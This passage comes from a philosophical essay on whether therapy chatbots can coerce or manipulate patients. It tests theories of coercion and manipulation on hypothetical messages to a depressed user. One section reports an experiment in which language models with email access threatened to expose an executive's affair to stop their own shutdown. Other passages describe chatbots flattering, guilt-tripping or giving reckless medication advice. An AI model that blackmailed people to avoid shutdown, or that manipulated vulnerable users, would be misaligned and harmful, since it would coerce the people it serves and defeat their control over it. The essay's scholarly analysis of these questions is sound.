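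Whether a powerless chatbot can coerce Nora therefore depends partly on what other chatbots have done. If no program had ever revealed a user's secrets, no such reputation would support the threat to tell her employer. She might still believe it, but only because she misunderstood how chatbots work. Anderson distinguishes threats that depend on a victim's irrational beliefs from ordinary coercion, because they lose their force once the victim learns better. Exploiting such beliefs may still be immoral. For example, a patient with paranoid delusions might be certain that a therapy chatbot can read her thoughts and report them to the police. A threat to do so could count as coercion under Nozick's conditions, but Anderson would probably classify it as something else.

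Anderson also notes that people may not believe a threat that relies on unfamiliar powers, "no matter how terrified the target ought to be". In 2019, a threat from a chatbot that really could send emails might have frightened few people. Now that many people have heard of programs that send emails and make purchases, even a chatbot that cannot do these things might bluff convincingly.

Anderson thinks the victim's belief in the threat is still not enough for coercion. In his example, Smith threatens to smash Jones's car with a sledgehammer unless Jones pays him $50. If Jones could simply keep the car in his garage, Anderson would deny that Smith had coerced him into paying. He would also want to know whether Jones could disarm Smith, retaliate or call the police, and what Smith would gain by smashing the car after Jones had refused. On Nozick's account, most of these facts matter only if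 they affect what Jones believes.

Nora could defend herself by complaining to the company that runs the chatbot, which might suspend the program, or by telling her employer about her depression before the chatbot does. Telling her employer would remove the threat, but her employer would then know what she was trying to keep private. For the same reason, blackmail often works on people who are otherwise capable of looking after themselves.

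Anderson treats blackmail as a mixed category. He is less concerned about people whose secret is their own bad behaviour, since they put themselves in the blackmailer's power. He takes blackmail more seriously when the secret is something like a person's ancestry or homosexuality, and exposure could endanger her or make it hard for her to function in society. Depression is not a misdeed, so Nora belongs in the second group if exposure would seriously damage her life. If it would only cause a few awkward conversations at work, the chatbot would have blackmailed her without having much power over her.

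He also doubts that threats to withdraw company are coercive. Private associations can fine or expel their members, but these penalties have force only to the extent that people want to belong. A state can also seize property or imprison people who do not care about its approval. A chatbot is like a private association in this respect, because its threat to stop talking has no force against a user who is indifferent to it. The exception is a monopoly over something essential. Anderson includes medical care among the goods that give a sole supplier coercive power, so if a health system closed its clinics and left patients with one chatbot, whoever controlled that chatbot would have more power over them than any companion app has.

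Nozick and Anderson also disagree about threats that fail. If Nora ignores the message and takes her tablets, Nozick would call the message at most attempted coercion. Anderson counts a seriously meant bluff as coercion whether or not it works. A researcher who looked only at compliance would miss a chatbot whose threats all failed.

### Passing on somebody else's threat

A chatbot that has no power of its own may speak about, or on behalf of, someone who does. Suppose Nora's clinic will remove her from its list unless she attends an appointment on Friday, and a chatbot tells her so.

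If the chatbot only found the clinic's letter among documents Nora uploaded, it has given her a warning. In Anderson's example, one man plans to beat a second if the second does a certain thing, and an acquaintance warns the intended victim. The warning may put the victim under great pressure, but the acquaintance did not create the danger and may be doing him a favour. Similarly, Nora would be worse off if the chatbot had not told her about Friday.

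The clinic might instead have set up the chatbot to send such messages. The chatbot would then convey the clinic's proposal, as a letter or a receptionist might, and its own lack of power would be irrelevant because the clinic can remove Nora from its list of patients. Anderson similarly says that an official who keeps to her role does not herself coerce anyone, although the state may coerce people through her. On Wertheimer's account, the clinic's message would be a threat only if Nora had a right to remain a patient without attending, but most clinics can reasonably expect their patients to attend occasionally.

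The most troubling possibility is that the clinic has no such rule and its chatbot made it up, as chatbots sometimes do. If an unconnected chatbot told Nora that the clinic would drop her, that would be a false warning. Anderson considers false warnings generally less dangerous than threats because the victim can check them, as Nora could by phoning the clinic. But if the clinic's own chatbot writes "we will remove you from our list", Nora receives what looks like a threat from the clinic itself. The bluff works because the clinic really could remove her, even if nobody there knows about the message.

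### What chatbots could do by 2026

The discussion so far has assumed that the chatbot can only produce text. This is still true of many therapy chatbots, but general-purpose chatbots increasingly act through other software. By 2026, users could connect some of them to their email, calendars and web browsers, and have them send messages or fill in forms. Developers often make these chatbots ask permission before doing anything important, which restricts how they use their power but does not remove it.

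If Nora had connected her email so that the chatbot could track her appointments, it might have her employer's address and be able to write to him. She could disconnect her email, but sending a message takes only a few seconds. The chatbot could therefore carry out its threat to expose her, and even on Anderson's account the argument would depend on how badly exposure would damage her life and how easily she could prevent it.

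A chatbot with access to Nora's pharmacy account could cancel her repeat prescription without threatening her. Nozick would not call this coercion, because it does not work through a threat that changes her mind. Anderson thinks that directly preventing people from acting is one of the main forms of coercion, so for him the answer would depend on whether losing the prescription restricts Nora enough. A single cancellation seems too minor, since she could probably get another prescription from her doctor, but a program that controlled all her access to medicine might restrict her enough.

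In experiments, language models with access to email have sometimes used it against people. In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional business's email system. A model could learn from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash made this threat in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%.

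These messages are ordinary blackmail threats in form, and in the fictional company the models could have carried them out. But the researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being shut down, and knew of no real case of such behaviour. Anthropic has since reported that its newer models do not blackmail anyone in this test. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how likely a therapy chatbot is to threaten a patient, but they do show that a language model can make a threat it has the means to carry out.

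### Protective alerts

A chatbot's power to contact other people is not always a danger to the patient. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can alert parents when ChatGPT detects signs that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm. People review the conversation first, and the company said it might contact emergency services if a life was in danger and it could not reach a parent. By 2026, adults could also choose a trusted contact to receive such alerts.

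Sending an alert of this kind can anger a patient or betray a confidence, but it is not a threat, because it makes no demand and gives her no choice to make. Merely telling users in advance that alerts are possible is not a threat either, even though some of them may hide suicidal thoughts as a result. Nozick's example of an employer who announces that the factory will close if the workers vote for a union helps to explain why. The employer is threatening the workers if he would rather keep a unionised factory open but has committed himself to closing it in order to frighten them, whereas he is warning them if he would prefer to close it and says so only to inform them. The distinction depends on whether he chose the consequence partly to make a vote for the union less attractive.

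A company that alerts a patient's sister because the patient might die does so to protect her, not to discourage her from being honest. It would probably prefer her to be honest. But suppose the chatbot tells Nora that unless she stops taking her tablets, it will report to her sister that she is suicidal. The alert would then serve to punish disobedience, and the warning would be a threat even if Nora had chosen her sister as her trusted contact.

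It is harder to classify a message that tells a suicidal patient to ring a crisis line now or the company will contact her sister. The company mentions the sister partly to get the patient to ring, but it may also intend to contact the sister simply because a patient who does not ring is still in danger. The handout describes a similar case, in which an employer really would prefer to close the factory but announces this to influence the vote, and reports disagreement about whether he is threatening or warning the workers. Nozick thought that a teacher who tells a lazy student that he will fail is giving a warning, because the teacher would fail him anyway. The message about the crisis line seems closer to the teacher's if the company would contact the sister for the patient's safety whether or not the prospect persuaded the patient to ring.

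Wertheimer would ask what the patient has a right to. If she freely agreed to such alerts, contacting her sister probably does not leave her worse off than she ought to be. But people who depend on others do not always agree freely, as Jacobs's example of Miriam and her pill bottle shows. The bottle's flashing and reports do not themselves threaten her, but her family could use the reports to threaten her with a move to a nursing home if she does not take her tablets.

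Anderson would still call an act coercion if it protected the patient. If a chatbot's alert leads the police to restrain someone who is about to jump from a bridge, the police have coerced her, and almost everyone would think they were right to. The chatbot informed the police, but they were the ones with the power to restrain her.

### When the argument holds

Under Nozick's conditions, a chatbot that cannot carry out a threat can still coerce a user who does not know this, if the threat works. Most adults would probably not believe a text-only chatbot that threatened to have them arrested, but frightened or poorly informed patients might, and they are the ones who most need protection.

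Under Wertheimer's tests, the chatbot's threats count as coercion less often, though usually because the user has no right to what it threatens to withhold or because she has a reasonable alternative. For one of these reasons, a threat to end the conversation will normally not count as coercion. A believable threat to reveal a diagnosis may well meet both tests for coercion, whether or not the chatbot can carry it out.

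On Anderson's account, the argument holds for a chatbot that has no power over the patient and gives her no good reason to think it does. Most chatbots fit this description fairly well when ethicists began writing about them. A program that can read a patient's email and write to her employer fits it poorly, and the same may become true of less capable programs that patients cannot tell apart from it.

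On all three accounts, a patient who complies with a chatbot has not been coerced unless it threatened or forced her. In the original version of her case, Nora stopped her tablets because a chatbot advised her to, and it did not suggest that it would do anything to her if she kept taking them. The advice may have been reckless, and she may have followed it because she was lonely or because the chatbot flattered her. But the chatbot did not coerce her, and the same would be true of any number of patients who followed the advice for the same reasons.

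## The view that a chatbot can manipulate without making threats

The chatbot that advised Nora to stop her tablets may have manipulated her, although it did not coerce her. It would have needed no power over her to do so, because conversation is often enough to manipulate someone. A coercer changes what will happen to someone who refuses, while a manipulator usually leaves the person's options unchanged and, as the philosopher Joseph Raz put it, "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

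*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018; revised by Robert Noggle in March 2026) begins with ten tactics that Irving might use to influence Tonya after he has run out of reasons to give her and does not want to use force. He could charm her, exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, make her feel guilty, nag her, or make her doubt her own judgement until she relies on his. He could do nearly all of this by text message. The tactic closest to a threat is letting Tonya know that he will sulk or end the friendship if she doesn't do what he wants.

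In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) compare ways a car dealership manager might get her staff to work late. She can argue that customers shop later in summer, offer overtime pay, or threaten to sack anyone who goes home. In each case the staff understand what she is doing. But if she has no authority to sack them, Susser and colleagues regard the threat as deception in the service of manipulation. On their view, a chatbot that bluffs about writing to Nora's employer is manipulating her, even if its lack of power means that it isn't coercing her. Nozick would say that it was coercing her.

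### Four messages to Nora

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, so it helps to test their definitions on the same examples. Suppose that the chatbot might send Nora any of these messages on the evening she asks about her antidepressant:

- An accurate and complete summary of the risks and benefits of stopping, including how to taper the dose.
- Flattery, to the effect that someone as strong and self-aware as Nora does not need tablets.
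- "I will be lonely if you go", when Nora types that she is about to log off and ring her sister.
- A recommendation for an online course in managing low mood without drugs. Everything the chatbot writes about the course is true, but the company behind the chatbot earns an undisclosed commission on each sale and chose the course for that reason.

Nora knows throughout that she is talking to a machine. Several of the definitions refer to the manipulator's intentions, and philosophers disagree about whether a program can have any. We will assume for now that people at the company chose each message for its effect on her.

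### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. The person is unaware of the influence, or cannot easily become aware of it because the manipulator has undermined assumptions that are usually reliable. They add that the manipulator must intend to hide the influence and succeed in doing so.

The best example offered for this view involves a martini drinker who agrees that she ought to drink less. Her friends know that she worries about her weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will probably see them, and she stays sober that evening. Nobody has told her anything false, and she has made a choice that she considers better. But she would feel manipulated if she found out why the articles had appeared. If her friends had instead tempted her by parading martinis in front of her, she would have known what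 they were doing and could have taken it into account.

The commission fits this definition well. Someone who asks for health advice can normally assume that the adviser is not being paid to recommend a particular answer, or would say so. The company has made that assumption false, and Nora could not tell this from reading the recommendation.

Guilt trips suggest that manipulation need not be hidden. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows a case from Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is dangerous and keeps telling her over a weekend that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes. Janice feels terrible and cancels. Mike has hidden nothing, but most people would say he manipulated her. Moti Gorin has a nastier case, in which an employee openly tempts a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic to start drinking again,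 in order to win a promotion they both want.

Susser and colleagues deny that such cases are manipulation. They argue that if the target cannot resist, the other person has coerced her, and if she can resist but doesn't, she has acted on a bad reason. Neither description fits Janice. Mike did not threaten her, so on most accounts of coercion he did not coerce her. She did act on a bad reason, but Mike supplied it and kept repeating it because he knew it would work.

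Klenk adds that if manipulation must stay hidden, a target can prevent it by noticing. Suppose a car salesman plays on a customer's pride and she notices. The hidden-influence view implies that he has not manipulated her, although he behaved exactly as he would have with a customer who fell for it. Susser and colleagues could reply that he attempted manipulation, much as a liar whom nobody believes has attempted deception. But Klenk also worries that the view makes it the obvious policy to train people to be more alert, rather than to restrain those who manipulate them. That would protect patients poorly, because they often turn to a chatbot when they are too tired or low to be alert.

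### Reasons, good and bad

Other philosophers look at what manipulation does to a person's reasoning. The clearest example would be subliminal advertising, if a message too brief to notice could send a cinema audience out for a Coke, as people once feared. But according to the encyclopedia, none of Irving's tactics bypasses Tonya's reasoning so completely. Flattery would not bypass Nora's either, since she might spend an hour thinking about how strong she is.

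If manipulation were instead any influence that works by something other than reasons, far too much would count. A graphic picture of a diseased lung may stop someone smoking without telling him anything new, and a candidate who wears a suit to an interview hopes to make an impression that one day's clothes do not really justify. As a middle way, Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently" engage a person's capacity to reflect. Susser and colleagues object that "sufficiently" requires a moral judgement, which causes a problem when manipulation is justified. Sunstein accepts that it may be right to manipulate someone to save a kidnapping victim. But if misleading the kidnapper is justified, one could equally conclude that his capacity to reflect was engaged as much as he was due, and therefore that he was not manipulated.

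Gorin makes a more fundamental objection, that manipulators sometimes offer good reasons. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, illustrates this with a politician who cares nothing for the environment but discovers that voters do. She gives them sound arguments for protecting it, and they elect her. The voters have reasoned well, but Klenk thinks she has manipulated them. Gorin proposes that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. The politician would presumably have made the opposite case if the voters had felt differently.

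The paid recommendation resembles the politician's campaign. Nora could check every fact about the course and reason correctly from those facts, but the company would have praised a different course if that one had paid more. Some readers may think the politician was insincere but not manipulative. Juries don't feel manipulated by barristers who argue for clients they privately doubt, probably because juries know this is a barrister's job. If so, the problem with the politician and the company is that their audiences think they are sincere, which is a reason to return to the view that manipulation is hidden influence.

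Massimo Renzo gave the most careful recent version of the reasoning view in 2025. He thinks manipulators use a person's reasoning rather than bypassing it. They intentionally interfere with her efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she does the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. This explains the flattery better than the older versions do. Even if stopping the tablets were right for Nora, being called strong would be a bad reason to do it. The encyclopedia's reservation is that it is unclear which of the many kinds of reason matter here. Nora's dislike of the side effects is a reason to stop and her risk of relapse is a reason not to, so a message might help her respond to one and distract her from the other.

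### Trickery

Noggle's own account, first published in 1996, treats deception as one form of manipulation. He holds that beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone's state of mind fall short of these ideals. Shakespeare's Iago is the standard example, because he gives Othello unfounded suspicions and a jealousy that Desdemona's behaviour does not justify, as well as false beliefs.

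The flattery is trickery in this sense because it encourages Nora to believe that a strong character protects people from relapse, and it draws her attention away from her medical history. But a developer might sincerely believe that strong people don't need antidepressants. Noggle's original 1996 definition uses the influencer's own view of the ideals, so this developer would have made an honest mistake. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, by which the developer manipulated her. Mike's case is also a problem for Noggle's definition, because Mike thinks that Janice ought to feel guilty. By that definition he isn't manipulating her, even though he is very good at guilt trips.

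A more general objection is that some manipulators do not trick anyone. Klenk imagines Mark, a terrible cook, who tells his wife, Carola, "Eat the food I cooked for you or I will hurt myself." He just wants her to eat lunch and isn't trying to give her a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Friends who press someone to smoke, or a teenager who nags for a new phone, may be equally frank.

Noggle revised the theory in *Manipulation* (2025) to cover such cases. He now defines manipulation as influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake. The mistake may be a faulty state of mind, as before, or it may be acting against one's better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. A parent who buys the phone to stop the nagging, while still thinking it a bad idea, makes the second kind of mistake. Carola's case is harder to fit under this definition because, if Mark means what he says,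 eating a bad lunch may be the most sensible thing she can do, yet he has still manipulated her.

Shlomo Cohen, who published a rival theory in the same year, also doubts that pressure works through akrasia. The question remains open. In their editorial *Manipulation* in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, De Marco and Davies announced a debate between the two for September 2026, with comments from four other philosophers to follow in March 2027.

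### Pressure and the lonely chatbot

It may be simpler to accept that pressure itself can be manipulative. Faden, Beauchamp and King described a case of manipulation in which a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that he needs it, but he agrees because he is intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with the doctor. He could have refused, though it would have been awkward. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver argue that manipulation becomes coercion when the incentives are so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them.

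Manipulation doesn't always involve pressure. The paid recommendation puts none on Nora, who could ignore it without discomfort, and neither does a conjuror's misdirection put any on his audience. Most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure therefore claim only that it is one form of manipulation. Not all pressure seems manipulative, either. Joel Rudinow would count pressure as manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a weakness that he supposes will make the target unable to resist. A company would meet that condition if it wrote "I will be lonely if you go" for users who had confided that they hated letting people down.

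Whether this borderline message is manipulative depends on why Nora stays. If a housebound friend told her the same thing, it might be an honest reason to stay another half an hour. It would become manipulative if the friend was exaggerating or said it every time Nora got up to leave. But if a program cannot be lonely, as most people assume, nobody will suffer when Nora logs off, and the message gives her no reason to stay.

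She may stay because she believes that the chatbot will miss her. In that case the company has deceived her, and defenders of almost any definition could agree that it manipulated her. Or she may know that it is a program and still feel too guilty to close the laptop. She has no false belief and the influence is obvious, so the hidden-influence account does not apply. But she is under real pressure, and if she thinks she ought to be calling her sister, Noggle's revised theory also applies. Or she may find the message sweet and stay because she was already enjoying the conversation. In that case it is hard to see how anyone has manipulated her, although the company may have tried.

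An emotional appeal is not manipulative just because it makes someone feel bad. The encyclopedia suggests that if Tonya is planning something seriously immoral, Irving may not be manipulating her by making her feel guilty about it. Similarly, the chatbot might write that Nora's sister would be hurt to learn that Nora had stopped taking her tablets without telling anyone. Nora wrongs nobody by logging off, but this message, if true, concerns a real person's feelings, and she may be glad of the reminder.

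### Carelessness

Klenk thinks that the other definitions concentrate too much on what manipulators set out to do, and that the important thing is what they fail to care about. On his account, one person acts manipulatively towards another if two conditions hold:

1. He aims to get her to do, think or feel something by means of a particular method.
2. He disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

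The second condition concerns the method rather than the outcome. A parent may be sure that a small child has good reasons to put on a coat, but if he gets her to do so with a silly song, he has not tried to show her those reasons. Klenk accepts that this is manipulation and suspects that it is often permissible.

Klenk applies his account to Headspace, a meditation app that sends its users reminders to be mindful. To judge whether the reminders are manipulative, he would ask whether the designers would still have chosen them if the reminders had not shown users any reason to be mindful. If the designers only wanted people to open the app more often, the reminders are manipulative, even if they appear openly on the screen. The account also covers Mike's guilt trip, which is hard to explain on the hidden-influence view, and the politician's good arguments, which are hard to explain on the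 trickery view.

Klenk's most surprising result is that the company can act manipulatively even by sending Nora the accurate summary. The summary is not manipulative if the company chose it because it would help her see what counts for and against stopping. But if the company tested several replies and kept this one only because users who received it came back the next day, it would have used flattery just as readily. On Klenk's account, the company has then acted manipulatively, although a conscientious pharmacist might have sent Nora the same summary word for word.

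The obvious objection is that this view makes nearly everyone who sells anything a manipulator. The candidate in the suit would probably count too, because she would have worn it whether or not it revealed a reason to hire her. Klenk accepts this conclusion about sellers, but replies that his concept is morally neutral, so it does not imply that all these people are doing something wrong. He also allows that coercion may be a form of manipulation. His account is useful for examining how a company designs its chatbot, but it differs greatly from what most people mean when they complain of being manipulated.

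### Where the verdicts diverge

The table shows how the definitions apply to the four messages. "Subverting reason" refers to Renzo's version and "trickery" to Noggle's original account.

| Definition | Accurate summary | Flattery | "I will be lonely if you go" | Undisclosed commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | If she does not notice what it is doing | If she believes it | Yes |
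| Subverting reason | No | Yes | If it keeps her there for a bad reason | If it leads her to choose badly or for a bad reason |
| Trickery | No | Yes | Yes | If the company wants her to think the advice impartial |
| Pressure | No | No | Yes | No |
| Carelessness | Only if the company did not care whether it informed her | Yes | Yes | Yes, if any wording that sold the course would have done |

The message about loneliness openly puts pressure on Nora, while the paid recommendation conceals something from her without any pressure. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a chatbot and still disagree about whether it manipulates its users, because one is thinking of guilt trips and the other of hidden sponsors.

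The views come closest to agreeing about flattery. On the pressure view, flattery isn't manipulation, because it makes saying yes pleasant rather than making saying no unpleasant. On the hidden-influence view, it depends on whether Nora notices the flattery. If she thinks "it's buttering me up" and stops taking her tablets anyway, Susser and colleagues would say that she acted on a bad reason.

Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues asked whether chatbots are manipulative if patients know they are talking to one. Chatbots can still be manipulative on each of these definitions, though the hidden-influence view would require something else to be hidden from the patient, such as a commission.

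Some philosophers doubt that any definition will fit every case. Felicia Ackerman argues that no single feature is necessary or sufficient for manipulation. Cohen thinks that cases resemble clear examples to varying degrees, depending on features such as whether the influence exploits a weakness, how open it is, and how far it departs from what people expect in the situation. Barnhill argues that for many purposes it is more useful to identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether that sort of influence is a problem. A clinic choosing a chatbot would learn more from hearing that it conceals commissions than from hearing that it is manipulative.

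### What disclosure changes

Disclosing to users that they are talking to a machine corrects one false belief, which matters most for the message about loneliness. A patient who thought a person was typing would have good reason to take that message seriously, while one who knows it comes from a machine has at least some reason to doubt it. But the company would still be contradicting itself by telling her both that nobody is there and that somebody will miss her.

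Disclosure helps much less with the other messages. Susser and colleagues discuss the graphic health warnings on cigarette packets. Health authorities use information and disgust to get people to smoke less, and people understand this well enough without knowing any psychology. If it emerged that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce the warnings, hoping that smokers would take up drinking instead, Susser and colleagues think the public would rightly feel manipulated, even though the warnings were just as true and everyone knew that the government had put them there. Nora is in a similar position with the paid recommendation, because she knows that a program wrote it but not who benefits from it.

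A company could disclose more by telling Nora about the commission and explaining that it uses the message about loneliness because earlier users stayed online longer when they saw it. It would not have to explain how a language model works, just as health authorities do not have to explain why disgust puts people off smoking. The test for Susser and colleagues is whether Nora can rely on her ordinary assumptions. If people normally assume that praise reflects something about them and that recommendations are unpaid, the company would need to correct those assumptions.

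On their view, sufficient disclosure would end the manipulation. On the other views it might not, because pressure does not depend on ignorance. Klenk imagines Marianne, a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter's algorithm favours posts that stir up her emotions. She knows that the radicals she follows want to provoke her, but she still comes away more resentful of the media and the left. Nora could likewise read a notice that the chatbot's messages are meant to keep her online, disapprove, and still feel a pang when she goes to close her laptop.

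Disclosure also risks shifting responsibility onto the patient. Klenk objects to the hidden-influence view partly because it suggests that people who could have uncovered the manipulation were at fault for not doing so. A company might find that suggestion convenient, because if Nora bought the course after scrolling past a line about "commercial partners", the company could say that she had been told.

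Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, makes a legal case against relying on disclosure. The European Union's AI Act depends heavily on transparency, but Krook argues that a therapeutic chatbot can harm people through months of seemingly insignificant conversations even if they know it is a machine. The risk is greatest when the user wants support and the company wants profit. Krook also thinks that labels may deepen users' trust, though this needs to be tested by experiment. Krook at first describes manipulation too broadly, as influencing a person's decisions, which would include the accurate summary. The argument is more convincing with Krook's later, narrower description of manipulation as working through deception or trickery. A user may know that she is talking to a machine without knowing that it is reinforcing her low mood.

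### Manipulative but not always wrong

People usually mean "manipulative" as a criticism, but most philosophers prefer not to make wrongness part of the definition, because they want to identify what someone did before they judge it. Manipulation that helps the person, for example, may not be wrong.

Suppose one night Nora is in danger of harming herself, and the chatbot's message "I will be lonely if you go" keeps her typing until her sister arrives. The message is still false and still works by guilt, but few people would wish the chatbot had let her go. The encyclopedia describes a similar case, in which Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision when she is tempted to go back. Irving seems right to have done so, but an honest way would have been better. Philosophers call such an act pro tanto wrong, meaning that there is a reason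 against it, which other reasons can outweigh. By the same reasoning, the chatbot should first have tried telling Nora truthfully that her sister was on her way and wanted her to wait.

Jacobs holds the stricter view that manipulation is always impermissible. At the other extreme, Cohen argues in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* that it is not inherently bad. People constantly use it as a "social lubricant" that helps them cooperate and get past psychological barriers when reasoning would not help. If a chatbot put a patient at ease with light conversation before asking how much he drinks, Cohen would probably call that manipulation and see nothing wrong with it. But he and Jacobs disagree less than they appear to, since she counts only hidden influence as manipulation, while he includes many kinds of everyday tact. Jacobs's rule is still hard to accept in the case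 of Nora's crisis, at least if Nora stayed because she believed the message.

A good result does not always excuse the manipulator. Suppose the course suits Nora and her mood improves. The company has not harmed her, and Sarah Buss would add that it did not take away her autonomy, since manipulation typically leaves people to make their own choices. But Nora might reasonably be angry when she learned about the commission. Patricia Greenspan's explanation is that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship. Nora asked for advice about her health, and the company used the occasion to sell her something. Sophie Gibert would say that manipulation is never wrong in itself, only when it infringes some other right, such as a right to know that an adviser is being paid. If Nora has such a right, the company wronged her whether or not its message was manipulative.

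Inferring manipulation from a choice that looks foolish would also be a mistake. Sarah Skwire thought the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller did this in *Phishing for Phools*, their book on manipulative selling. In her view, they were too quick to see manipulation wherever people poorer than themselves had spent money in ways the two economists considered irrational. A doctor who disapproves of Nora's decision could make the same error. Nora had her own reasons for stopping her tablets, and she might still have stopped after reading the accurate summary.

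## The view that only the people behind a chatbot can coerce or manipulate

The four messages to Nora were easier to judge on the assumption that people at the company had chosen each one for its effect on her. In practice, developers train a language model, and the model produces the replies. The line about Nora being too strong to need tablets could therefore reach her without anyone at the company having written it, wanted it or known about it. Many philosophers think that coercion and manipulation must be intentional. If they are right, and a program has no intentions, then either somebody used the chatbot to manipulate Nora or nobody manipulated her.

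### The chatbot as an instrument

Most standard accounts of coercion and manipulation require the influencer to have an aim. Faden and Beauchamp hold that only a purposeful agent can control someone, and Nozick's first condition for coercion is that the coercer aims to influence what the other person does. Susser and colleagues require a manipulator to intend to hide the influence, and in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) they define online manipulation as a use of information technology. On this definition, the manipulator is whoever uses the technology. A blackmailer who puts a threat in a letter is the one making the threat, and the same seems true if he has a chatbot deliver it.

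There is a good reason to think manipulation requires an aim. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) gives the example of Daniel, who is three months sober and has left a partner he used to drink with. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has changed what Daniel wants without giving him any reason to want it, but has not manipulated him. The obvious explanation is that the stranger was not trying to do anything to him.

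On this view, a company can manipulate people even if nobody there thinks of what they are doing as manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who requires only that a manipulator has an aim and is reckless about how he achieves it. Klenk's carelessness account is similar. Suppose a company wants Nora to come back every night and doesn't care what its chatbot says to get her to do so. Baron could say that the company manipulated her, even if nobody there had thought about flattery.

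The view has more trouble when the people behind a system neither schemed nor acted recklessly. In another of the Cardiff examples, an engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to suggest videos that will interest people, and measures interest by how long they watch. After some training, the algorithm shows users propaganda calling for insurrection, next to advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise, while others are horrified but cannot look away. The engineer had no idea this would happen. The instrument view implies that nothing manipulated the horrified viewers into watching, even though it is tempting to say that something did.

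Chatbots have surprised their makers too. Krook recalls that in 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* journalist, that it loved him and encouraged him to divorce his wife. Presumably no one at Microsoft wanted this. If Roose had been lonelier and had taken the advice, the instrument view would treat his divorce as the result of an accident rather than manipulation.

### Tool or agent

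Writers on psychotherapy have mostly treated this dispute as a question of whether a chatbot is a tool or an agent. Sedlakova and Trachsel (2022) built their ethical analysis around that question in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence in Psychotherapy*. They argue that conversational AI cannot be an equal partner in a conversation, as a human therapist can, and that its role should be limited to specific functions. In a commentary on their paper, Hurley, Lang and Smith (2023) place conversational AI on a continuum between tool and agent, because it lacks some core features of agency.

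Agency seems to lie on a continuum, because it involves several abilities that do not always go together. A chess program can select moves that lead to a win, but it cannot understand why cheating would be wrong. Manipulating someone probably requires only the ability to select means that lead to a result, while deserving blame requires something like the ability to understand why an act is wrong. A chatbot could therefore be enough of an agent to manipulate Nora without being enough of one to be at fault.

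Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues found that much of the disagreement was about responsibility. Some authors deny that a program without consciousness can be fully responsible for anything. Others worry that if people stop regarding chatbots as tools, the companies and clinics that program, check and introduce them will feel excused. This worry is reasonable, but it doesn't show that chatbots are tools, since an owner can be liable for a dog's bite even though the dog acts on its own.

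Sedlakova has since proposed a different comparison in DIZH's *DSI Insights* (2025), suggesting that people think of such a program as a fictional character rather than a digital therapist. The comparison explains how a chatbot can sound caring when nobody is there to care, and it may help patients keep some distance. It is less helpful in deciding who manipulated Nora, because a developer, unlike a novelist, does not write every line the character speaks and may be as surprised by a reply as the patient is.

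### Manipulation without an intention

Jessica Pepp and her co-authors argue in *Manipulative Machines* (2022) that manipulation does not require an intention. As they summarise it for Cardiff University, a feature or behaviour is manipulative if two conditions hold:

1. It tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making.
2. It is there partly because it tends to influence people in this way.

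The second condition is meant to exclude cases like Daniel's. The stranger's face has the first property for Daniel, but it would have looked the same whatever effect it had on him. The Instagram algorithm, by contrast, shows people propaganda partly because propaganda kept earlier viewers watching longer than they would rationally have chosen to. Similarly, if the chatbot flattered Nora because flattery won approval during its training, then on this account it manipulated her, whatever its developers intended.

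The first condition has the same problem as older theories of manipulation, because it covers only influences that bypass a person's reasoning. Flattery, for example, rarely bypasses reasoning completely. The account would work better if it also covered influences that distort reasoning.

The account may also include too much. Suppose a factory tries twenty recipes for crisps and keeps the one that sells best, without knowing that it sells best because people can't stop eating it. The recipe meets both conditions, yet few people would say that the crisps had manipulated them. Pepp and her co-authors could accept this result or restrict the account to things that communicate. The second option seems better. It would still cover the chatbot, which influences Nora by telling her things about herself and her illness that she treats as advice.

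### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues take a more practical approach. They want to know how a researcher could detect manipulation by an AI system when its designers did not intend it, and they identify four matters to examine:

- **Incentive:** whether influencing people in a certain way would have increased the system's reward, the score that its training tries to maximise.
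- **Intent:** whether the system reliably acts on that incentive, as part of a systematic pattern and not by chance.
- **Covertness:** how far people are unaware of the way the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** whether people end up worse off than they would have been without the influence.

None of these is simple to establish. A system can have an incentive to flatter people and never learn to do it, and an untrained system could produce a manipulative sentence at random. Asking users whether they noticed an influence may prompt them to say yes. Judging harm means estimating how someone would have changed anyway. In Nora's case, that means guessing whether she would have stopped her tablets without the chatbot. Carroll and colleagues therefore offer no final definition of manipulation, although they think covertness is probably necessary. They would call influence coercion if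 it is open and the person does not accept it, but this fits guilt trips no better than the hidden-influence view does.

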